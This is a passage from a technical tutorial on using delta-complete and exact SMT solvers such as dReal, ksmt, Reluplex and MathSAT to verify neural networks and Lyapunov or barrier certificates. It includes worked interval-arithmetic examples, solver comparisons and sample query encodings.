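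The "only if" also needs qualifying. The counterexamples prove that no condition can simply be dropped, but an operator that violates one may still be harmless. For example, an operator might leave every box wider than 1 untouched and prune smaller boxes properly. It keeps some large boxes that cannot contain a zero, but the algorithm splits those anyway. The ODE paper claims only that well-defined operators are sufficient.

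Anyone who relies on unsat answers depends most on the condition that pruning never discards a solution. If a bug violates this condition, the solver can "prove" a false safety property. A bug that violates only one of the other conditions makes the solver run forever or return a spurious delta-sat.

Solvers combine many pruning operators. The default solver in Ibex, an interval library, chains several, including an interval form of Newton's method and linear relaxations of the constraints. If each operator only shrinks boxes and keeps every solution, so does the whole chain. The choice of which side of a box to split affects only speed. To make that choice, Ibex estimates which variable has the most influence on the constraints.

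Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018) show in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* that even a "for all" constraint can serve as a pruning operator. Let x stand for the unknown coefficients of a Lyapunov function, and suppose g(x, y) ≥ 0 must hold for every state y. The solver searches for a state b that violates the constraint for some x in the current box, then prunes the box with g(x, b) ≥ 0. Because the search has a numerical tolerance δ′, it might return a spurious b that prunes nothing. To prevent this, the solver searches for g(x, y) ≤ −ε, with ε larger than δ′. Any b it finds then satisfies g(x, b) ≤ −ε + δ′ < 0 for some x in the box and is a real counterexample. With δ = 0.05, their prototype took 44 seconds to find a quadratic Lyapunov function for a damped pendulum, on states between 0.1 and 1 from the equilibrium.

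### A tanh query by hand

Consider a network with one input, two tanh neurons and the output

f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x).

The safety condition is f(x) > 0 for every x in [0.5, 1]. The solver therefore searches for an x in that interval where f(x) ≤ 0, and it can discard any box on which the lower bound of f is above 0.

Since tanh is increasing, its values at the ends of the interval give

- tanh(2x) in [tanh 1, tanh 2] ≈ [0.7616, 0.9640]
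- tanh(x) in [tanh 0.5, tanh 1] ≈ [0.4621, 0.7616]

The lower bound on the difference is tanh 1 − tanh 1, which is exactly 0, and the upper bound is about 0.502. The interval still includes f(x) = 0, which would violate the property, so the solver cannot determine from these bounds whether the property holds.

The solver splits the interval at 0.75 and repeats the calculation:

| Box | Lowest tanh(2x) | Highest tanh(x) | Lower bound on f |
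|---|---|---|---|
| [0.5, 0.75] | tanh 1 ≈ 0.7616 | tanh 0.75 ≈ 0.6351 | 0.126 |
| [0.75, 1] | tanh 1.5 ≈ 0.9051 | tanh 1 ≈ 0.7616 | 0.144 |

Both bounds are positive, so the solver discards both boxes. The stack is now empty, so the solver returns unsat, which proves the condition for every real number between 0.5 and 1 after only two evaluations.

A stronger pruning operator would have finished without the split. Over the full interval, tanh(2x) is at least tanh 1 and tanh(x) is at most tanh 1, so tanh(2x) ≤ tanh(x) can hold only if both equal tanh 1. But tanh(2x) equals tanh 1 only at x = 0.5, and tanh(x) equals it only at x = 1, so no x satisfies the constraint. HC4, the first operator in Ibex's default chain, works backwards from the constraint to the variables in this way.

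The number of splits depends on the margin. The true minimum of f on the interval is about 0.2024, at x = 1. If the condition were f(x) > 0.2, the margin would be 0.0024, and the simple bound test would need six splits, which would produce seven final boxes. The boxes would be 0.125 wide on the left and narrow to about 0.016 next to x = 1, where the condition comes closest to failing. The uniform grid from the existence proof would need about 280 points for the same condition with δ = 0.002.

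### The dependency problem

In the example, the first interval computed for f on [0.5, 1] was [0, 0.502], about five times as wide as its true range of about 0.202 to 0.300. The lower bound came from using x = 0.5 in the first term and x = 1 in the second, although both terms contain the same x.

The dependency problem arises because interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as if it could vary independently. For example, x − x is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1]. Splitting helps because the occurrences can differ less within a shorter interval.

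This overestimation is severe in neural networks because every neuron in a layer depends on the same inputs. A neuron that follows a wide layer sums many terms that share variables, and their overestimates add up too. The error also compounds with depth. Suppose, leaving out activations, that each layer turns two values u and v into u + v and u − v. Two such layers produce 2u and 2v. If u and v start in [−1, 1], the true ranges are then [−2, 2], but interval arithmetic gives [−4, 4]. After ten layers, the true ranges are [−32, 32] and the computed ones are [−1024, 1024].

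The solver must then compensate with more splits, which require a lot of computation when there are many inputs. Halving every side of a box produces 2ⁿ smaller boxes for n inputs, or 1,024 for ten inputs. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes splitting the input space as intractable for high-dimensional data such as images. Expressing each neuron's bounds as functions of the inputs preserves some of the connections that would otherwise be lost, and *No Soundness in the Real World* describes this as a way to reduce the problem.

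### Combining the interval solver with a SAT solver

For a query that contains an "or", such as one with a ReLU, branch-and-prune replaces simplex as the theory solver. The whole search stops and returns delta-sat the first time the interval solver returns delta-sat.

Gao and colleagues prove that the combined solver is delta-complete when the pruning operators are well-defined. The standard form of the query matters to this result because it contains no negations, so the SAT solver never requires the interval solver to establish f ≠ 0.

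After an unsat answer, the interval solver could report only that this combination of constraints failed. For a network with 20 undecided ReLUs, that would rule out one of 1,048,576 combinations. A conflict explanation can rule out more because it is a smaller set of constraints that already contradict each other. To find one, the interval solver can record which constraints removed values during the pruning that emptied the boxes. The other constraints removed nothing, so the same pruning steps would work without them. If the explanation involves the cases of only two ReLUs, the SAT solver adds a clause that rules out every combination containing those two cases, a quarter of the total.

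Suppose the tanh example is part of a larger query that contains the alternative "tanh(2x) ≤ tanh(x) or y ≥ 5", with x in [0.5, 1], and many unrelated ReLUs. Once the interval solver has refuted the tanh constraint, its explanation contains only that constraint and the bounds on x. The SAT solver can then fix y ≥ 5 for the rest of the search instead of retrying the tanh constraint with each combination of ReLU cases. The new clause has no tolerance attached because unsat answers are exact.

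Zufferey (2016) describes dReal as running a SAT solver on the Boolean part before interval propagation. In *Efficient Solving of Large Non-linear Arithmetic Constraint Systems with Complex Boolean Structure*, Fränzle, Herde and colleagues (2007) have the SAT solver control interval propagation directly, so techniques that speed up SAT solving also apply to the arithmetic. They report solving systems with several thousand arithmetic constraints over thousands of variables.

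### Rounding outward

The calculations so far used exact numbers, but a computer stores only finitely many floating-point values and must round the rest. An interval solver therefore rounds every lower end down and every upper end up. Each computed interval then contains the exact one, so an unsat answer is still a proof.

A machine that keeps only three decimal places would round the lowest value of tanh(2x) on [0.5, 0.75] down from 0.7616 to 0.761 and the highest value of tanh(x) up from 0.6351 to 0.636. The lower bound is then 0.125, slightly below the exact bound of 0.126 but still positive. On [0.75, 1], the rounded bound is 0.905 − 0.762 = 0.143, so the proof still holds on both boxes. On the full interval, rounding lowers the bound from exactly 0 to 0.761 − 0.762 = −0.001.

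Rounding to the nearest value would be unsafe. On [0.5, 0.75] it would give 0.762 − 0.635 = 0.127, which is higher than the exact bound. In a query with a smaller margin, an error in that direction could make the solver discard a box that contains a violation.

Outward rounding keeps unsat answers sound at every δ, but it also limits how small δ can usefully be. In double precision, each operation adds a relative error of around 10⁻¹⁶, and these errors accumulate over long calculations. If δ is smaller than the accumulated error, ♯f(B) can stay wider than δ no matter how many times the solver splits the box.

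The protection also depends on the mathematical library that computes functions such as sin and exp. Gao, Kong and Clarke (2014), in *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions*, report a bug they found while building dReal. With rounding set to upward, a standard C library returned a value above 10⁵³ for sin(−2.437592), although sine never exceeds 1.

An interval solver can record an unsat run as a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Each pruning step becomes a small claim, such as "y = x² has no solution with x in [1.7, 2] and y in [1, 2]". The checker confirms this claim by computing [1, 2] − [1.7, 2]² = [−3, −0.89], which excludes 0. It must also confirm that the boxes together cover the original region. If a claim is too hard for simple interval arithmetic, the checker calls the solver for a more detailed proof.

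dReal and a proof checker were tested on 916 nonlinear formulas from the computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest packing of spheres. With δ = 0.001 and a limit of five minutes per formula, dReal returned unsat for 107, and the checker validated 72 of those answers. Most of the remaining proofs were too large or broke into too many subproblems to check in time. Checking could take far longer than solving. For one formula with six variables, dReal took 1.7 seconds, but the proof had over two million lines and took 204 seconds to check.

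## Choosing a solver by the guarantee it gives

An unsat answer from a delta-complete solver is as strong as one from an exact solver. Solvers differ in which functions they accept, what they return when they find no proof, and whether they are guaranteed to terminate.

### Exact answers for ReLU networks

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) extends the simplex algorithm to handle ReLUs without first splitting each one into two cases. Each ReLU gets two variables, b for its input and f for its output, which must satisfy f = max(0, b). Simplex allows assignments that violate some variables' bounds and fixes the violations one at a time. Reluplex fixes violated ReLU constraints in the same way.

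One example is a network that computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which always equals x. The query is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0, so the initial output is too low.

1. It raises f₁, the output of the first ReLU, to 0.5. The network's output is now 0.5 as well.
2. The first ReLU is now broken, because f₁ = 0.5 but b₁ = 0. Reluplex sets b₁ to 0.5, which makes x = 0.5 and b₂ = −0.5.
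3. The second ReLU still holds, because f₂ = 0 = max(0, −0.5). All constraints hold, so the answer is sat with x = 0.5.

This search never split a ReLU. Harder queries require splits, and in the worst case Reluplex splits all n ReLUs. That leaves at most 2ⁿ linear problems, and simplex decides each one if it selects variables by a suitable rule.

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove properties of 45 collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. The algorithm is exact, but their implementation uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, so rounding errors could affect a particular answer. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, also accepts other piecewise linear functions, such as max-pooling.

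### Exact answers for polynomials

Z3, cvc5 and Yices2 can decide queries that contain products of variables. Their exact methods build on cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD), which cuts space into finitely many cells so that each polynomial in the query is positive, negative or zero throughout each cell. The solver then needs to test only one point per cell.

For the polynomial x² + y² − 1, which is zero on a circle, CAD first finds the values of x where the number of roots in y changes. These are −1 and 1, and they divide the x-axis into three intervals and two points. Between −1 and 1, each vertical line crosses the circle twice, which gives five cells: below the circle, on its lower arc, inside it, on its upper arc, and above it. There are three cells at x = −1, three at x = 1, and one on each side beyond them. The polynomial's sign is constant within each cell, so checking one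 point in each of the 13 cells is enough to answer any question about its sign.

Eliminating a variable produces new polynomials from pairs of old ones, so the number of polynomials can roughly square each time. Ten polynomials could become 100, then 10,000, then 100 million after three eliminations. This repeated squaring makes the worst-case running time doubly exponential in the number of variables.

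Solvers are designed to avoid building the full cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD). Yices2 assigns values to variables one at a time. *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics* (Gallego-Hernández, Lipparini and Mansutti, 2026) explains that this lets Yices2 restrict the CAD computation to the neighbourhood of an assignment that failed. cvc5 uses a variant called cylindrical algebraic coverings, which collects ranges of impossible values only until they cover the whole real line. Both methods can still be very slow in the worst case.

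A solver that can decide polynomial constraints in principle may also return "unknown". *Solving Non-linear Constraints in the CDCL style*, by Brauße, Korovin and colleagues, reports that cvc4 (the predecessor of cvc5) did so on a polynomial query that Z3 and Yices solved almost instantly.

### dReal

dReal accepts polynomials, exponentials and trigonometric functions, and always answers either unsat or delta-sat. According to dReal's website, δ is 0.001 unless the user sets another value with the option "--precision". The website's sample input names its logic QF_NRA, the standard label for nonlinear real arithmetic, although the formula contains arcsin, sin and cos. Another solver that accepts QF_NRA may therefore reject a file written for dReal.

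The timings by Brauße and colleagues show how dReal's speed depends on the margin. One family of queries asks for a point inside a ball of radius r and a point outside a ball of radius 8 with the same centre, where no coordinate of the two points differs by more than 0.01. As r approaches 8, the query comes closer to having a solution:

| r | Gap between the balls | dReal's answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
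| √37 | 1.92 | unsat | 0.01 s |
| √49 | 1 | unsat | 0.03 s |
| √62 | 0.13 | unsat | 2.00 s |
| √63 | 0.06 | unsat | 12.38 s |
| √64 | 0 | delta-sat | 0.01 s |

For r = √63, Yices took 0.10 seconds and Z3 took more than an hour.

Another query is to place four points in a square with sides of length 2 so that every two are more than 2 apart. The best placement is at the corners, where neighbouring points are exactly 2 apart, so the query has no solution and its margin is zero. dReal returned delta-sat in 0.05 seconds, which is correct by the definition of delta-sat, and MathSAT proved the query unsat in about 8 seconds. With six points, the query is much further from having a solution. MathSAT needed 0.40 seconds, but dReal had not finished after eight hours, so its guarantee of eventually stopping doesn't help a user with limited time.

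dReal's maintenance is a practical concern. The version that Gallego-Hernández and colleagues tested in 2026 was 4.21.06.2, and the number points to June 2021. The installation instructions for that version cover Ubuntu 18.04 and 20.04 and macOS 10.14 to 11, all of them old releases. On a newer system, the Docker image is probably the easiest route. dReal also has a Python interface and an Apache 2.0 licence. The website describes a "--proof" option for recording unsat proofs, but anyone who needs it should first check that the installed version supports it.

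### How ksmt learns from failed candidates

ksmt takes another route to delta-completeness. Brauße, Korovin and colleagues (2021), in *The ksmt calculus is a δ-complete decision procedure for non-linear constraints*, describe it as a calculus, meaning a set of rules that a solver can apply. It first separates the query into a linear part, which may contain "or", and a list of nonlinear constraints. Then it builds a candidate solution by giving the variables rational values one at a time.

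Two kinds of conflict can arise. If the linear constraints leave no value for the next variable, ksmt combines them into a new linear constraint that rules out the values assigned so far. If a nonlinear constraint fails at the candidate, ksmt adds a linearisation, a linear constraint that every solution of the nonlinear constraint satisfies but the candidate does not. After either conflict, ksmt withdraws the latest values until no linear constraint is false.

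Their example has two linear constraints, y ≥ x/4 + 1 and y ≤ 4(x − 1), and one nonlinear constraint, y ≤ 1/x.

1. ksmt sets x = 2. The linear constraints now allow any y from 1.5 to 4, and it picks y = 8/3.
2. The nonlinear constraint fails, because 8/3 is greater than 1/2. ksmt takes the midpoint of these two numbers, 19/12, and adds the constraint "x ≤ 12/19 or y ≤ 19/12". No solution is lost, because if x is above 12/19, then 1/x is below 19/12, and so y must be too.
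3. It withdraws the value of y and tries y = 84/55, or about 1.53. This fails as well. The new midpoint is 223/220, and ksmt adds "x ≤ 220/223 or y ≤ 223/220".
4. With x = 2, y must now be at least 1.5 and at most about 1.01. This conflict is purely linear. Eliminating y from the constraints gives x ≥ 4/3 and x ≤ 220/223.
5. No x satisfies both, so the answer is unsat.

Two failed candidates were enough for ksmt to rule out the whole plane. It tests single points and uses linear reasoning to extend each failure to a region, whereas dReal's branch-and-prune evaluates constraints on whole boxes.

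This should suit neural networks, because a linear solver handles their weighted sums without the dependency problem. Only the activation functions and other nonlinear terms need linearisations.

The shape of a linearisation affects how much it excludes. For differentiable functions, Brauße and colleagues use tangents. Suppose the constraint is y ≤ tanh x and the candidate is x = 1, y = 0.9. The candidate fails, because tanh 1 ≈ 0.762. For x ≥ 0 the curve of tanh lies below each of its tangents, so ksmt could add

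x < 0 or y ≤ 0.762 + 0.42(x − 1).

This removes everything above the line for x ≥ 0, whereas a small box around the candidate would remove only nearby points.

### What the ksmt proof covers

In its original form, ksmt returns exact answers but may keep adding linearisations forever. For example, if the query for a tanh network contains y = tanh a, ksmt searches for rational values of a and y, but tanh a is irrational for every rational a except 0. So no candidate with a ≠ 0 can satisfy the equation exactly, even if the network violates the safety condition.

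Brauße and colleagues solve this by adding a rule that returns delta-sat when a candidate satisfies the linear constraints exactly and the nonlinear ones to within δ. For a constraint f(x) ≥ 0, the solver computes f at the candidate with an error of at most δ/4.

- If the result is at least −δ/2, the true value is at least −3δ/4. The candidate satisfies the weakened constraint.
- If the result is below −δ/2, the true value is below −δ/4. The solver uses the modulus of continuity to find a distance ε within which f changes by at most δ/4. Since f is negative throughout that neighbourhood, the solver can exclude all of it.

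Each failed candidate for a given constraint is therefore at least ε away from the earlier ones. For example, at most 121 such points fit in a unit square when ε = 0.1 and distance is the larger of the two coordinate differences. Any bounded region can hold only finitely many such points, so the procedure must stop. However, the bound grows as quickly with dimension as the uniform grid does, so the search may still be long.

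The proof covers bounded queries that use any computable functions but no "for all" quantifiers. Its guarantee is slightly stronger than dReal's because ksmt never relaxes linear constraints. For example, ksmt keeps all ten equations exact in the earlier chain of ten doubling neurons. Errors in tanh equations can still accumulate.

The ksmt software is less advanced than the theory behind it. Brauße and colleagues call their implementation prototypical, and Gallego-Hernández and colleagues reported in 2026 that it does not support transcendental functions, so ksmt's guarantee for tanh networks is currently only theoretical.

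### Sound solvers that may never stop

MathSAT and cvc5 handle transcendental functions by incremental linearisation. Like ksmt, they learn linear constraints from failed candidate solutions, but they get a complete candidate from a linear solver before checking the nonlinear functions.

Suppose the query is "x is between 0.5 and 1, and exp(x) ≤ 1.6". The solver replaces exp(x) with a new, unconstrained variable E. The linear solver returns x = 0.5 and E = 0, which is wrong because exp(0.5) ≈ 1.649. The solver then adds the tangent at zero, E ≥ 1 + x, which holds for the real exponential everywhere. The next candidate might be x = 0.5 and E = 1.5, where E is still too low. A second tangent, taken near x = 0.5 and rounded down, gives E ≥ 1.64(x + 0.5). This makes E at least 1.64 on the interval from 0.5 to 1, so the linear query has no solution. Since the real exponential satisfies both added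 constraints, the original query has no solution either.

The unsat answer is exact, with no δ, but the process is not guaranteed to end. The only solution to exp(x) = 2 is ln 2, which is irrational, and the linear solver returns only rational candidates. Unless the solver has a separate way to show that a solution exists, it could add tangents forever.

Yices-TRA, the prototype by Gallego-Hernández and colleagues, replaces the linear constraints with polynomial ones and uses Yices2's exact procedure to solve them. For example, it can learn that

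1 − (x − π/2)²/2 ≤ sin x ≤ 1

for every real x. At x = 2 the lower bound is 0.908, very close to the true value of 0.909. A single polynomial can thus replace several tangents, but it is harder to reason about. The prototype supports sin, exp and π. With a fixed δ it may return sat, unsat or delta-sat, and it uses the tolerance only for constraints with transcendental functions. In its other mode, it halves δ after each delta-sat result and continues until it finds sat or unsat, if it ever does.

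All three of these tools can represent tanh networks, because y = tanh a is equivalent to (exp(2a) + 1) · y = exp(2a) − 1. The drawback is that this encoding introduces a product of variables for every neuron.

iSAT3 is closer to dReal. It uses interval constraint propagation, but Gallego-Hernández and colleagues list only dReal as working within the delta-satisfiability framework. If iSAT3 returns anything other than unsat, the user should not assume that it has the meaning of delta-sat.

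### How often the solvers find a proof

Gallego-Hernández and colleagues ran four solvers on 2,512 queries with transcendental functions, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. At δ = 0.001, Yices-TRA and dReal gave these answers:

| Solver | sat | unsat | delta-sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yices-TRA | 101 | 954 | 230 |
| dReal | not available | 643 | 558 |

MathSAT proved only 44 fewer queries unsat than Yices-TRA. Both solvers might never stop, yet both found far more proofs than dReal, which is guaranteed to stop.

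Yices-TRA returned unsat for 226 of the 558 queries on which dReal returned delta-sat, or about 40 percent. Both answers are correct, but a user who read delta-sat as "the network is probably unsafe" would often have been misled. Reducing dReal's δ to 10⁻⁹ barely changed its results.

The comparison is limited because Yices-TRA's developers ran it themselves, and the queries come from a 2018 paper on incremental linearisation, not from neural networks. A network repeats the same activation hundreds of times and chains the results, which may favour a different method.

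Results from SMT-COMP, the annual competition for SMT solvers, are even less informative about tanh networks. Its nonlinear real arithmetic category contains polynomial formulas, and delta-sat is not an accepted answer. A high rank in that category is relevant to networks with square activations and polynomial dynamics.

### When a query needs "there exists, for all"

Checking a finished certificate requires only an existential query, in which the solver looks for one state that violates a condition. Searching for a certificate is harder because the solver must determine whether there exist coefficients for which the condition holds in all states. Kong and colleagues extend delta-completeness to such exists-forall formulas by combining counterexample-based pruning with numerical optimisation.

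When the extension is used to search for a certificate, the user hopes for delta-sat, which is not exact, rather than the exact unsat answer that counts as success in verification. Suppose the solver must find a k between 0 and 0.9 such that kx ≥ tanh x for all x between 0.5 and 1. No such k exists, because even k = 0.9 gives 0.45 at x = 0.5, where tanh x is about 0.462. But the shortfall is only about 0.012, so with δ = 0.05 the solver may return delta-sat with k = 0.9.

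The remedy is a second query that fixes k at 0.9 and asks for an x between 0.5 and 1 where 0.9x < tanh x. Only an unsat answer would prove the condition, and here x = 0.5 is a genuine violation. The same check applies to any Lyapunov or barrier function that an exists-forall solver returns.

Control barrier functions can also lead to exists-forall queries, because a violation is a state at which every admissible input fails. Often the inner "for all" can be removed by hand. Suppose the dynamics are ẋ = p(x) + q(x)u, with a single input u between −1 and 1. The best choice of u is then 1 or −1, depending on the sign of ∇B · q, and the query becomes

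B(x) ≥ 0 and ∇B · p + |∇B · q| + α(B) < 0.

This contains no u and no "for all", so an ordinary solver can handle it. Unknown disturbances are easier still, because safety must hold for every disturbance. A violation is therefore one state together with one disturbance, and the query includes the disturbance as another variable.

### From the network to the solver

The following table compares the guarantees. Version numbers are those that Gallego-Hernández and colleagues tested in 2026.

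| Solver | Functions | Answers | Certain to stop? | Version or status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | linear, ReLU | exact sat or unsat | yes | 2017; succeeded by Marabou |
| Z3, cvc5, Yices2 | polynomials | exact sat or unsat, sometimes "unknown" | yes, with a complete CAD-based method | cvc5 1.3.2 |
| dReal | polynomials, exp, trigonometric and others | exact unsat, or delta-sat | yes, if all variables have bounds | 4.21.06.2 |
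| ksmt with δ | any computable function in theory, polynomials in the tool | exact sat or unsat, or delta-sat | yes, if all variables have bounds | prototype |
| MathSAT, cvc5 | sin, exp, π | exact sat or unsat | no | MathSAT 5.6.15, cvc5 1.3.2 |
| Yices-TRA | sin, exp, π | exact sat or unsat, or delta-sat | no | 2026 prototype |

To choose a solver, list every function in the query, including those in the dynamics and in the derivatives of the activations. Then work through these steps:

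1. If the query contains "for all", try to remove it by hand. If that fails, use an exists-forall procedure and check its result with a separate query.
2. If only linear constraints, ReLUs and maxima remain, use Marabou or another exact solver for piecewise linear networks.
3. If there are products of variables but no transcendental functions, use Z3, cvc5 or Yices2. If they run out of time, try dReal.
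4. If there are transcendental functions and every variable has bounds, run dReal alongside MathSAT and cvc5. The first unsat answer proves the condition, whichever solver returns it. If dReal returns delta-sat, let the others continue, because they may still find a proof.
5. If there are transcendental functions and some variable has no bounds, use MathSAT or cvc5, or restrict the claim to a bounded region and return to step 4.

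If the network is too large for any of these, a bound-propagation tool such as α,β-CROWN may still find a proof.

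## Writing the network and its safety condition as a formula

A solver's result applies to the formula it receives, so a mistake in the formula can turn a correct unsat result into a false safety claim. The example in the steps below is a network with one hidden layer of tanh neurons, hⱼ = tanh(wⱼ · x + bⱼ), and output V(x) = c₁h₁ + … + cₙhₙ.

1. **Fix a bounded input region.** Give every variable a lower and an upper bound, and keep the number of inputs small. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, verified a network that estimates a car's distance to a lane marker from a 256-pixel image. They placed a second network in front of it that draws the image from the distance and the car's angle, which left dReal with two inputs. Their proofs therefore cover the images this second network can draw,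 not everything a camera might record.
2. **Write the layers.** Include any preprocessing, such as normalising the inputs.
3. **Differentiate the certificate**, if there is one. The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh², so the values hⱼ can be reused:

   ∇V(x) = c₁(1 − h₁²)w₁ + … + cₙ(1 − hₙ²)wₙ.

For a sigmoid neuron with output s, the factor is s(1 − s). The product ∇V(x) · f(x) then gives V̇.
4. **Negate the condition.** "And" becomes "or", > becomes ≤, and < becomes ≥. The bounds on the region and the equations of the network stay as they are.
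5. **Split the query where that helps.** "P or Q" has no solution exactly when neither P nor Q has one. Separate queries can run in parallel, and their answers show which condition failed. The region can be split too. Serrano and colleagues divided theirs into 400 cells, evaluated the network at each cell's centre to find some of the failures with little computation, and then ran one query per cell.

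### A Lyapunov query in full

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, illustrate the encoding with a single neuron, V(x) = tanh(z) where z = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + b, and the system

ẋ₁ = −x₂², ẋ₂ = sin x₁.

The gradient of V is (1 − tanh² z) times the vector (a₁, a₂), which gives

V̇(x) = (1 − tanh² z)(−a₁x₂² + a₂ sin x₁).

On the square where both variables lie between −1 and 1, the query is

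−1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, x₁² + x₂² ≥ ε, and
[tanh z ≤ 0 or (1 − tanh² z)(−a₁x₂² + a₂ sin x₁) ≥ 0].

The constraint with ε leaves out a small ball around the equilibrium, where the margin shrinks to zero. The "or" allows two separate queries. With a₁ = a₂ = 1, b = 0 and ε = 0.01, an input file for the derivative query looks like this:

```
(set-logic QF_NRA)
(declare-fun x1 () Real)
(declare-fun x2 () Real)
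(assert (<= -1.0 x1))
(assert (<= x1 1.0))
(assert (<= -1.0 x2))
(assert (<= x2 1.0))
(assert (>= (+ (* x1 x1) (* x2 x2)) 0.01))
(assert (>= (* (- 1.0 (* (tanh (+ x1 x2)) (tanh (+ x1 x2))))
               (- (sin x1) (* x2 x2))) 0.0))
(check-sat)
```

The only correct answer is delta-sat, because V̇ is about +0.377 at x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 0. All other weights violate the condition too. When x₂ = 0, V̇ has the sign of a₂ sin x₁, so it is positive if x₁ has the same sign as a₂, and zero if a₂ = 0. This system has no Lyapunov function of any form, because x₁ never increases and so a trajectory that starts with x₁ < 0 cannot converge to the origin. Chang and colleagues use the example only to show the form of the constraint, but it is also a good test for an encoding program. If any choice of weights produces unsat for the full query, the program has a bug.

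The requirement V(0) = 0 does not appear in the query. Chang and colleagues include it in the training objective, which may leave V(0) only close to zero. Omitting the requirement can produce a false proof. For example, the system ẋ = x is unstable, but with V(x) = 2 − x² on |x| ≤ 1, both queries are unsat because V is at least 1 and V̇ = −2x² is negative away from the origin. The simplest fix is to define V(x) = N(x) − N(0), where N is the network, so that V(0) is exactly zero. In this example the corrected V is −x², so the query "V ≤ 0" is satisfiable and the false proof no longer goes through.

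The factor 1 − tanh² z is always positive, so dropping it from the derivative constraint leaves the solutions unchanged, but it does change the δ-weakening. At z = 5 the factor is only about 0.00018, so with δ = 0.001 the weakened constraint holds there unless −a₁x₂² + a₂ sin x₁ is below about −5.5. Without the factor, the weakened constraint fails whenever that expression is below −0.001. A certificate with several neurons usually has no common factor to remove.

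### A barrier query in full

The same system does have a barrier function. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, require B ≤ 0 on the initial states, B > 0 on the unsafe states and Ḃ < 0 wherever B = 0. These signs are the reverse of those in the earlier barrier examples. The negation is a single formula with two "or"s:

(x is initial and B(x) > 0) or (x is unsafe and B(x) ≤ 0) or (B(x) = 0 and Ḃ(x) ≥ 0).

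Let the region be |x₁| ≤ 2, |x₂| ≤ 1. The initial states have |x₁| ≤ 0.3 and |x₂| ≤ 0.3, and the unsafe states have x₁ ≥ 1.8. The candidate is again one neuron, B(x) = tanh(z) with z = x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 1. Split up, the formula becomes three queries:

- **Initial:** |x₁| ≤ 0.3, |x₂| ≤ 0.3, tanh z > 0.
- **Unsafe:** 1.8 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2, |x₂| ≤ 1, tanh z ≤ 0.
- **Boundary:** |x₁| ≤ 2, |x₂| ≤ 1, tanh z = 0, (1 − tanh² z)(−x₂² − 0.5 sin x₁) ≥ 0.

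All three queries are unsat. On the initial states, z is at most −0.55, so B is at most about −0.50. On the unsafe states, z is at least 0.3, so B is at least about 0.29. On the boundary, x₁ equals 1 + 0.5x₂, which lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the sine is positive and Ḃ is negative, with a maximum of about −0.416. The queries remain unsat when weakened with δ = 0.001, so a delta-complete solver must return unsat for all three.

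The proof covers trajectories only while they stay in the region. A trajectory could leave the region and reach an unsafe state outside it. One way to prevent this is to choose B so that all states with B ≤ 0 lie strictly inside the region.

The boundary query usually takes the most computation, because it contains the derivative and its solutions lie on a thin surface. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate, 2020) runs the initial and unsafe queries first and skips the boundary query if either finds a counterexample. If the boundary query times out, the method replaces B = 0 with |B| < 0.05. An unsat answer to the new query still proves the original condition, because the band contains the surface. However, a counterexample to the new query may lie in the band but off the surface.

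Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, avoid the equation altogether. They verified a car that follows a straight path under a tanh controller, using B(x) = W(x) − ℓ with a quadratic W and a constant ℓ. Their derivative query asks for any state in the region, outside the initial set, where

∇W(x) · f(x) ≥ −10⁻⁶.

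An unsat result proves the derivative condition on every possible boundary, because ∇B = ∇W for any ℓ. A binary search can then find an ℓ that separates the initial states from the unsafe ones, without repeating the slow query. The condition checked this way is stronger than safety requires, so the method may reject a valid barrier.

Their model also shows why it pays to simplify the dynamics before encoding them. For path direction θᵣ, angle error θₑ and speed v, Tuncali and colleagues write the rate of change of the car's distance from the path as

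−v sin(θᵣ − θₑ) cos θᵣ + v cos(θᵣ − θₑ) sin θᵣ.

By a standard trigonometric identity this equals v sin θₑ, which has one sine instead of four trigonometric terms.

### One variable per neuron or one large expression

There are two ways to write the layers. One gives every neuron its own variable and equation. The other substitutes each layer into the next until only the inputs remain. Consider a network with a single tanh neuron and output weight 4, on 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5, with the safety condition y < 3.625:

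- **Layered:** h = tanh(3x), y = 4h, y ≥ 3.625.
- **Substituted:** 4 tanh(3x) ≥ 3.625.

The largest output is 4 tanh 1.5 ≈ 3.6206, so the condition holds with a margin of about 0.0044. Both queries are unsat, and an unsat answer to either is an exact proof of the condition. The encodings differ in what the δ-weakening allows.

In the layered query, errors accumulate as they did in the chain of doubling neurons. The weakening lets h differ from tanh(3x) by δ, which the output weight multiplies to 4δ. The second equation adds another δ, so y may be off by 5δ. The safety inequality becomes y ≥ 3.625 − δ, which brings the total to 6δ. With δ = 0.001, the total is 0.006, which exceeds the margin, so the solver may return delta-sat. For instance, x = 0.5, h = 0.9061 and y = 3.625 satisfy the weakened query, although the real network outputs 3.6206 there.

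Weakening the substituted query relaxes only the inequality. A margin of 0.0044 then exceeds δ = 0.001, so a delta-complete solver must return unsat.

Substitution becomes less practical as networks get deeper, because every neuron's expression appears once in each neuron of the next layer. For a network with two inputs, three hidden layers of ten tanh neurons and one output, the layered encoding has 30 tanh equations. The substituted expression contains 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 occurrences of tanh, and each input appears 1,000 times. A solver can store repeated parts once to save memory and time, but the dependency problem remains. The drawback of the layered encoding is that it adds 30 variables that the solver may have to split.

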